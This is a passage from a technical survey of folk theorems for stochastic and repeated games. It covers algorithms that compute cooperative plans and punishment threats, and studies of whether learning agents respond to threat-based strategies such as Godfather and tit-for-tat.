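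Damage is a less effective deterrent in larger groups. Geng and colleagues consider groups of k players who pay into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r_A in a prosperous state or by r_B in a degraded one and divided equally. The chance of degradation equals the share of players who don't pay, and everyone has to pay for the state to recover. In a group that otherwise always cooperates, a single player who keeps its contribution saves 1 − r_A/k of it and causes degradation with a probability of only 1/k. If degradation would cost each player enough to make recovery worth paying for, the condition is

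k < r_A + δ(r_A − r_B).

With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, groups of four can sustain cooperation and groups of five can't.

When a deviation makes the situation that follows worse, the worse situation can serve as the punishment. No one has to decide to carry it out, so no one can fail to do so. However, it can't be aimed only at the offender. For example, if A neglects a shared kitchen, B has to cook in the dirt too.

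A slower recovery makes grabbing less attractive if players earn less while the prize is gone, because the penalty lasts longer. Suppose that in the vanishing-prize game each player earns 2 a round during the absence, instead of 3, and that both hold back again once the prize returns. At a δ of 0.9, the absence alone deters a grab if ρ is at most 0.39, which means an average absence of at least 2.6 rounds. In the earlier version, where the absence didn't reduce earnings, a slower recovery made grabbing safer because it delayed the fight.

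### Folk theorems for games that can recover

The folk theorem extends to stochastic games if deviations have no permanent effect on what the players can achieve or enforce. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) presented such a theorem for players who observe each other's actions. Dutta describes it as evidence of an underlying unity between stochastic and repeated games, even though stochastic games offer "a much richer set of deviation possibilities".

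Renault and Ziliotto (2018) summarise his conditions in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. In the long run, the payoffs that the players can reach together and their security values must not depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, so that players' payoffs can vary independently.

The condition on security values rules out deviations that make the offender harder to punish. If A disables B for good, A's security value rises from 1 to 5, and nobody can hold A to 1 any longer. Reachable payoffs matter because the players must be able to return to cooperation after a punishment and give the punisher its promised reward. Full dimension lets the players reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender, as in ordinary repeated games. Hörner and colleagues note that Dutta built his equilibrium by extending Fudenberg and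 Maskin's method, and that he could weaken full dimension if players can observe how the others randomise.

The vanishing prize meets these conditions for any ρ above 0. The prize always returns eventually, so a patient player's average payoff hardly depends on whether it is there at the start. Peace is worth more than the security value, so sufficiently patient players can sustain it. This is consistent with the formula, in which the smallest ρ at which the threat works falls towards 0 as δ approaches 1. If ρ is 0, each player averages 3 in the long run whatever anyone does. The reachable payoffs are then a single point, so players cannot reward or punish each other.

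It can be hard to tell whether long-run payoffs depend on the starting state. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) instead uses a condition on the moves between states, called irreducibility. A game is irreducible if, whatever any one player does, the others can play in a way that gives the game some chance of getting from any state to any other.

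They show that if this is possible at all, the other players can do it by choosing every action with equal probability. The game then has at least some fixed probability of reaching any given state in no more rounds than there are states. The present state therefore has little influence on the distant future, which is what patient players mostly care about.

In the version of the vanishing prize where a fight leaves the prize in place, for example, A can try to preserve the prize by matching B's choice, but they choose simultaneously. If B tosses a coin each round to decide whether to contest, there is a 1/2 chance in each round that exactly one of them contests and the prize disappears.

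Irreducibility covers games in which the state is outside the players' control, such as firms facing changes in demand, and also some in which the players' actions affect the state. As an example of the second kind, Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a model of firms that gain know-how when they make a sale and gradually forget it.

They advise keeping the set of states as small as possible. Suppose a modeller adds the players' last actions to the state. A state that includes "A contested in the last round" can then occur only if A contests, so A alone can prevent it. The enlarged game is therefore no longer irreducible, although the players' situation is the same.

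### When players see only the results

So far, B has known what A did. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also allow for players who see only the state and a public signal related to their actions. For two firms, the signal might be the market price, which falls when one of them sells more than agreed but also when demand is weak.

Punishment then relies on signals, which must provide evidence of whether a player has deviated and which player it was. Otherwise the players could discourage a deviation only by punishing everyone.

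In a repeated game, players can adjust each other's future payoffs after every signal. This is more complicated in a stochastic game, because a player's future payoffs also depend on the state the game has moved to. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore delay the adjustment until the game returns to the state in which it started. Until then, players choose actions based on the state alone. After the return, the signals they have seen along the way determine each player's payoffs from then on. Irreducibility prevents a player from putting off the return indefinitely, and the delay matters little to a patient player.

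Hörner and colleagues independently proved a folk theorem for the same kind of game. They let players draw conclusions from the state as well as from the signal, and they illustrate the difference with a game that has two states and no signals. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The player who acts can choose L, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or R, which gives the other player 3 and the acting player 0. The other player never sees the choice.

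The game stays in the same state with probability 1/10 after L and 9/10 after R. L is tempting because it pays more now and makes the game more likely to move to the other player's state, where the player who has just acted always earns more. Yet if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give each of them an average payoff arbitrarily close to 1.5, which is what they would get if both always chose R. A player who chooses R tends to stay in its own state for a long time, so frequent moves out of that state are evidence that it has been choosing L.

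If both actions led to the other state with the same probability, the players would have no such evidence. Both would then choose L every time and get 1 each.

The theorem also applies to some games that aren't irreducible. If two players take turns to move, for example, the state can be the other player's last action. A player can avoid some of these states forever by never choosing the corresponding actions, but patient players can still reach the same set of equilibrium payoffs from every state.

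### When recovery is slow

These theorems keep the probabilities of moving between states fixed and let δ approach 1. If the prize returns after twenty rounds on average, they apply to players patient enough to discount a payoff twenty rounds away only slightly.

Shortening the rounds is not equivalent to raising δ alone, because it also lowers ρ. If two players meet every hour instead of every day, the prize is less likely to return before their next meeting. For δ close to 1 and ρ close to 0, the condition in the vanishing-prize example is roughly ρ ≥ 1 − δ, and shorter rounds shrink both sides in proportion. If the prize takes twenty years to return on average, a rate of 5% a year, and the players discount the future at 10% a year, the threat fails however often they meet.

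In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games with Infrequent State Changes*, Peski and Wiseman study games in which rounds become very short while the rates of discounting and state changes per unit of calendar time stay fixed. They find that an arrangement can give every player at least its security value after every history and still produce payoffs that are not equilibrium payoffs.

This case seems more relevant to many real prizes. Two firms may react to each other every day, but if a price war ruins a market for a decade, reacting quickly doesn't restore it any sooner.

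### When there is no way back

An absorbing state is one that the game can never leave. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any game played only once can be described as the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to an absorbing state. If the payoffs there do not depend on the first round, two players in a prisoner's dilemma will both defect, however patient they are, because neither can be punished later. In some stochastic games, therefore, threats cannot sustain cooperation.

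Renault and Ziliotto argue that irreversible moves deserve study because they are common, citing investments, exhaustible resources and games in which each player acts once and chooses when. The most general results for such games are about whether equilibria exist.

Much of this work is about approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (Flesch and Solan, 2022) reports that Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player game with finitely many states and actions has such an equilibrium for every ε above 0 when payoffs are long-run averages. The same strategies also form an approximate equilibrium if the game is finite but long enough, or if the players discount the future but are patient enough. For more than two players, Flesch and Solan say that such equilibria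 are known to exist only in special cases. They extend Vieille's two-player result to other payoffs that a finite number of opening rounds can't affect.

Vieille's equilibria rely partly on monitoring, with each player checking whether the other uses each action as often as the plan requires. But the theorem only establishes that some approximate equilibrium exists, possibly one in which both players contest the prize, so it is much weaker than a folk theorem.

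It also does not establish that the threats are credible. Approximate subgame perfection would require that no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. Flesch, Solan and others showed in 2014 that some games have no strategies that meet this requirement if payoffs can depend in more general ways on the whole course of play, as Flesch and Solan (2022) report in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*. Discounted games with finitely many states and actions avoid this problem because the equilibria that Fink and Takahashi found are subgame-perfect.

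Weaker guarantees still hold with these general payoffs. Flesch and Solan prove that strategies always exist that give every player at least their security value, up to ε, after every history. With more than two players, a player's security value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. In *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games*, Solan (2018) studies simple strategies that give patient players a similar guarantee from each starting state. Such strategies need not form an equilibrium, because a player may still gain by deviating. Solan also notes that a version of the folk theorem holds for stochastic games if the players can receive correlated private recommendations as they play.

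In ordinary two-player repeated games, the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs approaches a limit as players become more patient (as δ approaches 1). Renault and Ziliotto constructed the first examples of stochastic games in which this set has no limit.

In the simplest game, A can stop the game at the start, which gives A 1/2 in every round and B nothing. If A continues, B can stop it in the next round, which gives B 1/2 in every later round and A nothing. If B continues too, they share a prize by taking turns, but they can switch only once. A gets 1 a round and B gets 0 until they switch, and then B gets 1 and A gets 0 forever. If they fail to coordinate, both get −1 forever.

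Neither player will continue unless it expects an average of at least 1/2 from sharing. Since the two shares never add up to more than 1, each must be exactly 1/2. If they switch after N rounds, A's discounted share is 1 − δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, A gets 0.469 if they switch after six rounds and 0.522 after seven. One of them always gets less than half, so A stops the game at the start and B gets nothing.

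When δ is about 0.906, switching after seven rounds gives each of them exactly half, and there is an equilibrium in which both do well. This equilibrium disappears if δ rises slightly. As δ approaches 1, it passes through infinitely many such values, with gaps between them, so the set of equilibrium payoffs does not converge.

In a repeated game, the players could correct a small imbalance later by switching back. The example works because the switch is final and the players cannot tolerate even a small imbalance. Renault and Ziliotto note that it would fail if the players could receive coordinated signals during the game. The players could then use a shared random signal to choose between six rounds and seven, for example, so that each expected exactly half. Renault and Ziliotto also construct a version that still works when the payoffs change slightly.

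Their last example is harder to dismiss. The players see each other's actions and know their current payoffs, but have only partial information about the state. Each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 0.25 and 0.35 for some values of δ arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others, also arbitrarily close to 1. This difference remains even if the payoffs change slightly or the players can communicate. Knowing that both players are extremely patient is therefore not enough to tell whether their payoffs will be high or low.

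Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, finds a general condition under which patient players' reachable payoffs and security values do not depend on their initial beliefs about the state. The players can then reward and punish one another flexibly even though the state is hidden, and he proves a folk theorem assuming that they all observe a shared random signal.

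## How are such strategies computed?

The folk theorems establish that suitable threats exist. Two agents on a grid also need to know which way to step and what to do when the other breaks the plan. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, observe that most algorithms for repeated games settle on stationary behaviour, in which a player ignores the past and acts as if it met new opponents in every round. One of the few exceptions they name is the method in Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005). It applies to two players who know the payoff table and care about their average payoff, and it turns the proof of the folk theorem into a procedure:

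1. Calculate each player's security value and the strategy with which the other player can hold it there.
2. Find an outcome, or a mixture of outcomes, that gives both players more than their security values.
3. Build a machine with finitely many states for each player. It plays the chosen outcomes in a fixed order and punishes the other player for a set number of rounds after any departure.

*Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) reports that step 1 takes the most computation. To punish A, B chooses the probabilities of its own actions to minimise a cap on A's payoff, where none of A's actions may earn more than the cap. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time: the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

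An equilibrium is easier to compute for a repeated game than for a game played once. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table that is played only once is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Players in a repeated game can avoid this difficulty because neither their plan nor the punishment for deviating from it has to be an equilibrium of a single round.

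### How long the punishment has to last

The required length of the punishment follows from the definitions by arithmetic, though this derivation is not Littman and Stone's own. Suppose the plan gives a player an average of v per round, the player can get at most M in one round by deviating, and its security value is s. If the player deviates, the machine punishes it for n rounds and then resumes the plan at the round where the deviation occurred.

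Each offence therefore inserts n + 1 extra rounds into the game. The offender gets at most M in one of them and averages at most s in the others. It gains nothing if these rounds average no more than v:

(M + ns)/(n + 1) ≤ v, or equivalently n ≥ (M − v)/(v − s).

| Plan and player | v | M | s | Rounds of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, both go to the sides | 88.3 | 94 | 46.5 | 1 |
| Simplified table, both hold back | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
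| Godfather's offer to the column player | 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Simplified table, A takes the goal every second round (B's side) | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The plan in the last row is unfair. B gets little more from it than from conflict, so B loses little in each round of punishment and the punishment has to last longer.

The length of the punishment needed also depends on where the plan resumes. B gets 0 in the rounds when A takes the goal and 3 in the others. If the machine always restarted at a round where B gets 3, B could use offences to skip the rounds where it gets 0, and the punishment would have to be even longer.

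As v approaches s, n grows without limit. The machine can still have a short description, because it can use a counter instead of a separate instruction for each round of punishment. Counting a million rounds takes about twenty binary digits.

Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm picks a few of the punisher's actions at random, mixes them with equal probability and checks how much the other player could still earn, which avoids the linear program. It then looks for an outcome that gives every player at least that much. In the grid, a player who chose between centre and side by tossing a coin would hold its opponent to about 70, already well below the 88.3 from cooperation.

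The algorithm usually works in large tables filled with random payoffs between 0 and 1. If the punisher mixes enough actions, the punished player's best payoff is close to 1/2, and about one outcome in four gives both players more than 1/2. The algorithm can therefore stop after inspecting a small part of a large table. It tends to fail in games close to zero-sum, where one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, because punishments in those games have to be exact. On 18 families of two-player test games, it beat linear programming on eight and lost on ten.

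### From tables to grids

Neither method suits the grid. A round has no fixed length, so a table of every complete plan would be infinitely large. Even if each player chose one fixed action for each position, the number of plans would grow exponentially with the number of positions. Munoz de Cote and Littman designed FolkEgal to work directly with the states of the grid.

FolkEgal computes the threats by solving two zero-sum stochastic games. In the first, A maximises its own payoff while B minimises A's payoff, ignoring its own. Solving this game gives A's security value, A's defensive strategy and B's attack strategy. The second game swaps the roles.

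Shapley's value iteration solves such games. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and uses it to build a small table for the next step from each state. Each cell contains the immediate reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. Solving the tables gives a better guess, and each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 180 sweeps are enough to reduce an error of 100 to less than 0.01.

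FolkEgal then computes the plans by treating the two players as one planner who chooses both players' moves and receives w times A's payoff plus (1 − w) times B's. With a single decision-maker, the game is a Markov decision process, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

Each plan corresponds to a point on a chart with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Players can alternate between plans, so they can also reach every point on the line between any two of these points. The planner's solution always lies on the edge of the region of reachable points, and changing w moves it along the edge.

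FolkEgal looks for the fair point, which maximises the smaller of the two players' advantages over their security values. It first sets the weight w to 1, which gives the best plan for A, and then to 0, which gives the best plan for B. If A's best plan gives B at least as large an advantage as it gives A, the search ends, because no other plan gives A a larger advantage. The search also ends if B's best plan gives A at least as large an advantage as it gives B.

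Otherwise, the target lies where the edge crosses the line of equal advantages. FolkEgal chooses the w at which its two current plans have the same weighted value and solves the planner's problem again. If no plan is better, the segment between the two plans is part of the edge, and FolkEgal mixes them to reach equal advantages. If there is a better plan, it replaces the current plan on its side of the line of equal advantages, and FolkEgal repeats the process.

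The players follow the resulting plan and use the attack strategies as threats. Munoz de Cote and Littman rely on Littman and Stone's method for the details of the punishment.

Under average payoffs, a long enough punishment can enforce any plan that gives both players more than their security values. FolkEgal therefore computes the plan without checking whether either player is tempted to deviate from it, and computes the threats separately.

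If the smaller advantage is no more than the chosen accuracy ε, FolkEgal assigns both players defensive strategies. This rule, as given in the published pseudocode, is right for zero-sum games but too simple for some others. Suppose A always gets 0, while B can choose a safe action worth 0.5 or a risky one worth 1 if A plays Top and 0 if A plays Bottom. A has no possible advantage, so both play defensively and B takes the safe action. But A is indifferent and may be playing Top, in which case B would do better with the risky action. Letting B play its best reply would fix this example.

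### Why the search is short

Every solution of the planner's problem also rules out some payoffs. The weighted value is constant along a line through the solution, and no reachable point lies beyond that line, or the planner would have chosen that point. The part of the chart still to be searched is therefore a triangle whose base joins the two current plans and whose other two sides lie along the constant-value lines through those plans.

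The next solution, P, falls inside this triangle, and its line runs parallel to the base. Everything above the line is now ruled out, which leaves a strip between the line and the base. The search continues in a smaller triangle at one end of the strip, and the rest of the strip is a trapezoid of the same height. The trapezoid's longer side is the old triangle's base, which is longer than the small triangle's side along the new line. The small triangle therefore has a smaller area than the trapezoid, and less than half the area of the old triangle.

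If the new line crosses the old triangle at a fraction t of its height, the new triangle has at most t(1 − t) of the old area, and t(1 − t) never exceeds 1/4. Munoz de Cote and Littman use the weaker bound of a half, which is enough for their purpose.

If the search stops early and takes the best point on the base, it loses at most the height of the remaining triangle. The angle opposite the base starts as a right angle and widens with each step, so the base is always the longest side. A triangle with height h then has an area of at least h²/2, which means that h is at most the square root of twice the area. With a starting area of ν, the loss after T steps is at most √(2ν/2ᵀ). It is no more than ε if

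T ≥ log₂(2ν/ε²).

Each additional decimal place of accuracy adds about seven steps to this bound. Each step can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The prisoner's dilemma grid needs only three steps. Munoz de Cote and Littman report the two plans at the end of the search, and the route to them follows from the payoffs:

1. A's best plan is to take the centre for 94 while B stands still and gets 0. B's best plan is the reverse. The starting triangle has an area of 94²/2, or 4,418.
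2. The two plans balance at w = 1/2, so the planner maximises the total payoff and finds the waiting plan. If A is the one who waits beside the goal, the payoffs are (89.3, 88.3). This plan replaces A's best plan, and the area falls to about 238.
3. The new pair balances at w = 0.06. The planner, who now cares mostly about B, finds the same plan with the roles exchanged, worth (88.3, 89.3). Both plans have the same total, so the triangle collapses to a line.
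4. The planner tries w = 1/2 again and finds nothing better. Mixing the two plans equally gives each player 88.8.

For an accuracy of 0.01, the bound would have allowed 27 steps.

The mixture is sometimes uneven. In the "asymmetric" grid, the players' advantages are equal if B concedes in 2 of every 21 rounds. Step 2 of the procedure for tables produces schedules of the same kind.

### What FolkEgal guarantees

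FolkEgal's plan and threats form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can raise its average payoff by more than ε. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and the largest payoff. Both players must see the state and each other's moves, and Munoz de Cote and Littman leave games with partial information to future work.

The threats are not guaranteed to be credible once players discount later rounds. FolkEgal can't detect an empty threat because it computes B's attack strategy from a zero-sum game that replaces B's real payoffs with the negative of A's. This causes no problem in the prisoner's dilemma grid, but in the "coordination" grid B would rather not carry out the attack strategy.

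Under discounting, it may also be impossible to sustain the plan itself. Take the simplified table (5, 3, 1 and 0) with δ = 0.4, which is too low for the threat of permanent contest to keep both players away from the goal. FolkEgal's reasoning would still lead to both holding back. The players could instead take turns taking the goal unopposed. The player whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and this alternating stream is worth 1.43 per round. Contesting would start a permanent fight worth only 1 per round. If a coin decides who goes first, each player expects 2.5 per round. An algorithm that first picks the best plan and then adds threats would miss this arrangement.

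### Computing the plan and the threat together

With discounting, an algorithm has to check the incentives while it builds the plan. It also can't assign a single value to each state, because how play continues from a state depends on whether it was reached by compliance or by an offence. In *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, Murray and Gordon therefore compute a set of payoffs for each state of a stochastic game.

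The algorithm starts with sets large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff. For each state and each pair of actions, it combines the immediate rewards with the payoffs available in the states that may follow. It then applies the general test from the previous section, discarding any combination that gives a player less than the player could get by deviating once and accepting the punishment. Repeating these steps shrinks the sets until only payoffs that the players can sustain remain.

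At δ = 0.4 in the simplified table, a player gains from holding back only if its later rounds are worth at least 4 each. The first estimate allows payoffs of up to 5, so the algorithm keeps mutual holding back on the first pass, with a value of at most 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. On the second pass, no available pair of payoffs gives both players 4, so the algorithm permanently discards mutual holding back but keeps turn-taking.

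In Murray and Gordon's method, the punishments are subgame-perfect equilibria, so the threats are credible. But someone has to find these equilibria first, and if they aren't bad enough for the offender, the algorithm will miss some cooperative plans. Murray and Gordon say their method doesn't work in every game, but that it is easy to check whether it applies.

These algorithms also need to approximate the sets, since the exact sets can have complicated shapes. In one test, two players each controlled one wheel of a robot and wanted to drive it to different landmarks, a problem with about 25,000 states. When the algorithm recorded the sets in only two directions, the players chose at random between two selfish paths. With four or more directions, it found a path that served both players.

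The exact version may never finish, because the sets can go on shrinking by ever smaller amounts. Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games*, stop when no set shrinks by more than a chosen tolerance. They also approximate each set from the outside with a fixed number of flat faces, so that they never discard a valid equilibrium. The running time is then polynomial in 1/ε. Players may still gain by deviating, but by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. In a 100-state test with single rewards between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.02 and γ = 0.9, this limit was 0.2.

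Mac Dermed and Isbell's method lets the user supply the threat. The version they tested uses the harshest punishment available, "even at one's own expense", so its threats aren't credible in general. It also became impractical beyond about 15 joint actions, which limited it to four agents.

Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, say that this earlier work lacks the formal analysis needed to support its main claims. They provide one for correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator privately recommends an action to each agent at every step. Their algorithm takes rewards and punishments from the sets it is computing, so nobody has to supply a threat. Because it also requires obedience to be worthwhile after every history, the threats are credible, apart from a small permitted incentive to disobey.

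They show why the first estimate must be too large rather than too small. In one of their games, play continues only while both players cooperate, and permanent cooperation is worth 3 to each. If the algorithm starts with a future value of 0, neither player has a reason to cooperate, so the estimate stays at 0. If it starts with every conceivable payoff, the sets of payoffs shrink towards exactly those that some equilibrium can deliver.

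There are two reasons to allow a small incentive to disobey. First, Gan and Majumdar construct a game in which the best equilibrium needs irrational probabilities, and every equilibrium with rational probabilities gives the coordinator the worst possible payoff. Second, they prove that if no such incentive is allowed, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones.

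With the tolerance, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal equilibrium in polynomial time when the discount factor and number of agents are fixed. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of agents, except in games where only a few of them act at once. The strategies depend on the whole history, but instead of writing them out, the algorithm stores the sets and uses them to compute each recommendation as play proceeds.

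If the strategies have to be stationary, and so can't use memory of past play, finding a nearly optimal equilibrium is NP-hard even with two agents, four actions each and three steps. Memory therefore makes the best equilibrium easier to compute and also allows better payoffs.

### Three or more players

With three players, even working out the harshest punishment is hard. The two punishers have to randomise, and how harsh they can be depends on whether they can randomise together. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and the third gets 0 if the other two match and it picks differently, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers share a secret coin toss, they always match and the third player guesses right half the time, for an average of 1/2. If they toss separate coins, they match only half the time and the third player averages 3/4.

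When the punishers can coordinate like this, linear programming still finds the best punishment. When they can't, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that even estimating the third player's security value closely is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each punisher names a point and a colour. The third player wins if the two answers are inconsistent with a valid colouring, or if it guesses a point that one of them named. With n points, the punishers can hold the third player's expected payoff to 1/n only if a valid colouring exists. Calculating the punishment would therefore reveal whether the network can be coloured.

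This would matter little if a milder threat were enough, so Borgs and colleagues prove a stronger result. Finding any Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, of a repeated three-player game is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played once.

The construction adds a third player, the "kibitzer", to a two-player game. In every round, the kibitzer names one of the players and an alternative action, and that player pays the kibitzer whatever it would have gained in the original game by switching to that action. In the simplified table, if both players hold back, the kibitzer can collect 2 from A by naming A and "contest". These payments replace the original payoffs. The players can avoid losing by making best replies to each other, and the kibitzer can avoid losing by copying one of them, so everyone averages 0 in equilibrium. If the players ever departed from a Nash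 equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could profit. An algorithm that finds an equilibrium of the repeated game must therefore also find a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The construction works because every gain is someone else's loss, so threats can achieve almost nothing. Assuming that PPAD problems are hard, it rules out a fast method that works for every three-player game, but many particular games may still be easy. For instance, Andersen and Conitzer's random punishments also work in large random payoff tables with three or more players.

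Borgs and colleagues require the strategies to run in polynomial time but let a deviating player perform any computation. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) argue that if the concern is that real players have limited computing power, the same limit should apply to the deviator. They also assume that secure public-key encryption exists and let players remember the results of earlier calculations.

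Under these assumptions, they find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. Everyone follows a set sequence of actions until one player departs from it. The others then use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to generate a long series of coordinated actions that look random to the offender. The offender sees every move but can't break the code in the time it has, so the punishers can hold its payoff down as if they shared a secret source of randomness.

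Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this basic version relies on empty threats, because punishing forever may hurt the punishers. They therefore construct a second version that satisfies an approximate form of subgame perfection for players with limited computing power. This version shortens the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin did, so that the punishers have a reason to complete it.

Encryption creates another problem for credibility. For any secret key, some short program happens to contain it, even if nobody can find that program efficiently. A player who switched to that program could read the punishers' messages, and this counts as a possible deviation under subgame perfection. The punishers therefore change keys often enough that a player gains very little from knowing any one of them.

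## Do learning agents find or use such threats?

FolkEgal works from the game's rules and payoffs, whereas a learning agent has to discover by trial and error which actions bring high payoffs, often while the other agent's behaviour is also changing. There is good evidence that an agent with a built-in threat can teach some learners to hold back. It is much less certain that learners come to threaten each other without a designer's help, because they can also cooperate for other reasons. To show that agents are using a threat, a researcher has to force one agent to stop cooperating and see how the other responds, or read that response from the other's learned rule.

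### Teaching a learner with Godfather

Littman and Stone paired Godfather with Q-learning agents. Godfather answers each refusal of its offer by holding the opponent to its security value. A Q-learner estimates the total discounted payoff that follows from each action. After every round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took, using the payoff it received and its estimate of what it can earn from then on. The learners had a δ of 0.9. They chose the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random to explore.

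One type of learner remembered its own previous action and kept separate estimates for the rounds that followed each action, while the other type remembered nothing. Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times for 30,000 rounds and averaged payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds of each run. The table shows what the learner's opponent earned per round in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

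| Learner | Opponent is a learner of the same type | Opponent always contests | Opponent is Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers its own last action | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |
| Remembers nothing | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |

Godfather plays tit-for-tat in this game, and its average payoff of 2.947 suggests that the learner had settled on holding back and contested only when exploring. Such a learner would choose at random in 10% of rounds and contest in half of those, or 5% of all rounds. Godfather would then average 0.9025 × 3 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0475 × 0 + 0.0025 × 1, or 2.9475, which is almost exactly what it earned.

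The learner could do so because it can predict Godfather's next action from its own last one. If it held back last round, Godfather will hold back now. Holding back forever is then worth 30 in total at a δ of 0.9. Taking the goal is worth 5 now, 0 in the next round while Godfather contests and the learner holds back, and 3 in each round after that, which comes to 29.3. If Godfather is about to contest, holding back is worth 27, and contesting once more before holding back is worth 25.3. The learner therefore does best to hold back in both cases, so it doesn't become a tit-for-tat player itself.

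A learner without memory can't tell when Godfather is punishing it. Suppose the learner mostly contests. Godfather then mostly contests too, so the learner usually gets 0 when it holds back. Godfather rewards it by holding back in the next round, but by then the learner is usually contesting again, so it gets 5 and raises its estimate for contesting. On average, holding back appears to earn 0.15 and contesting 1.2. If the learner mostly holds back, contesting still looks better, at 4.8 against 2.85. Even so, the learner's results varied widely between runs, and Littman and Stone think that Godfather sometimes got it to cooperate.

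A threat isn't always the teaching strategy with the highest payoff. Littman and Stone also tested Bully, which picks the action that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent makes its best reply, and then never changes it. In their game of chicken, Bully contests in every round. The learners give way because doing so earns them 1.5 instead of 1, and Bully averages about 3.37. Godfather averages 2.95 against the learner with memory and 2.85 against the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully earns only 1.2, because an opponent facing constant defection does better by defecting too.

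In Chicken, two learners also cooperated in a way that threats cannot explain. Each remembered only its own last action, so neither could respond to what the other had done, yet their payoffs averaged 2.87 each, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. From a preliminary look, Littman and Stone thought that both learners cooperated for a while, then one tried contesting and did well until the other adapted, and then both went back to cooperating. The cycle took a few dozen rounds.

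### What tit-for-tat guarantees against any learner

Godfather's results with one kind of learner might not carry over to others. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, study what a player can guarantee with a fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat guarantees that both players earn the same long-run average payoff.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent or fall far behind it. Once the opponent has taken the goal unopposed, the tit-for-tat player contests until the opponent gives way, so the players' total payoffs never differ by more than T − S. With the simplified payoffs, this is at most 0.001 per round over 5,000 rounds, so the learner's average payoff was within 0.001 of Godfather's 2.947.

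This makes tit-for-tat a good teacher. A learner that raises its own average payoff raises the teacher's by the same amount, and the highest equal payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is R, provided that 2R is greater than T + S. The argument applies to any learner that finds the improvements open to it, which the learner without memory often failed to do.

The guarantee fails with discounting, because a player that takes the goal first gets its 5 now and gives way later, when the loss counts for less. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy, however complex, can enforce equal payoffs in the discounted prisoner's dilemma. They also find that a player can enforce just as much by remembering only the opponent's last action and the probabilities with which it chose its own last action as it could with a longer memory.

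Other strategies in this family can lead a learner to accept an unfair deal. An extortionate player can ensure that its average payoff exceeds P by, say, twice as much as its opponent's does. With the simplified payoffs, an opponent that learns to maximise its own average against this strategy ends up holding back in every round, because any alternative would give it less. It gets 2.25, and the extortioner gets 3.5.

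### Learners at a contested gate

On a grid, a learner can easily fail to connect a punishment with the offence, because the starting positions don't show what happened in the last round. *Just Add Pepper* (Crandall, 2012) tests learners in a grid game in which two players race for gates. A player gets 10 points for passing through any gate and loses 1 for each move. If only one player enters gate 1, the other has to take a long detour to gate 4. If both try to enter it, gates 1 and 2 close and both have to go to gate 3. If both hold back, they can pass through gate 2 together. With the best routes, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are T = 7, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1.

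Eight learning algorithms each played 200,000 rounds against a tit-for-tat player, which chose its gate based on the learner's previous move. Holding back would have earned a learner 5 per round. Over the last 10,000 rounds, the learners averaged between 1.99 and 3.86, and none cooperated consistently.

Crandall explains that the algorithms learn a separate rule for each arrangement of players and gates, while this tit-for-tat responds to the outcome of the whole previous round. The learners therefore couldn't represent what the threat depended on or learn how their behaviour affected the other player. The teacher's threat was sound, because at payoffs of 7, 5, 2 and 1, a δ of 0.5 is enough for holding back to be the best reply to tit-for-tat.

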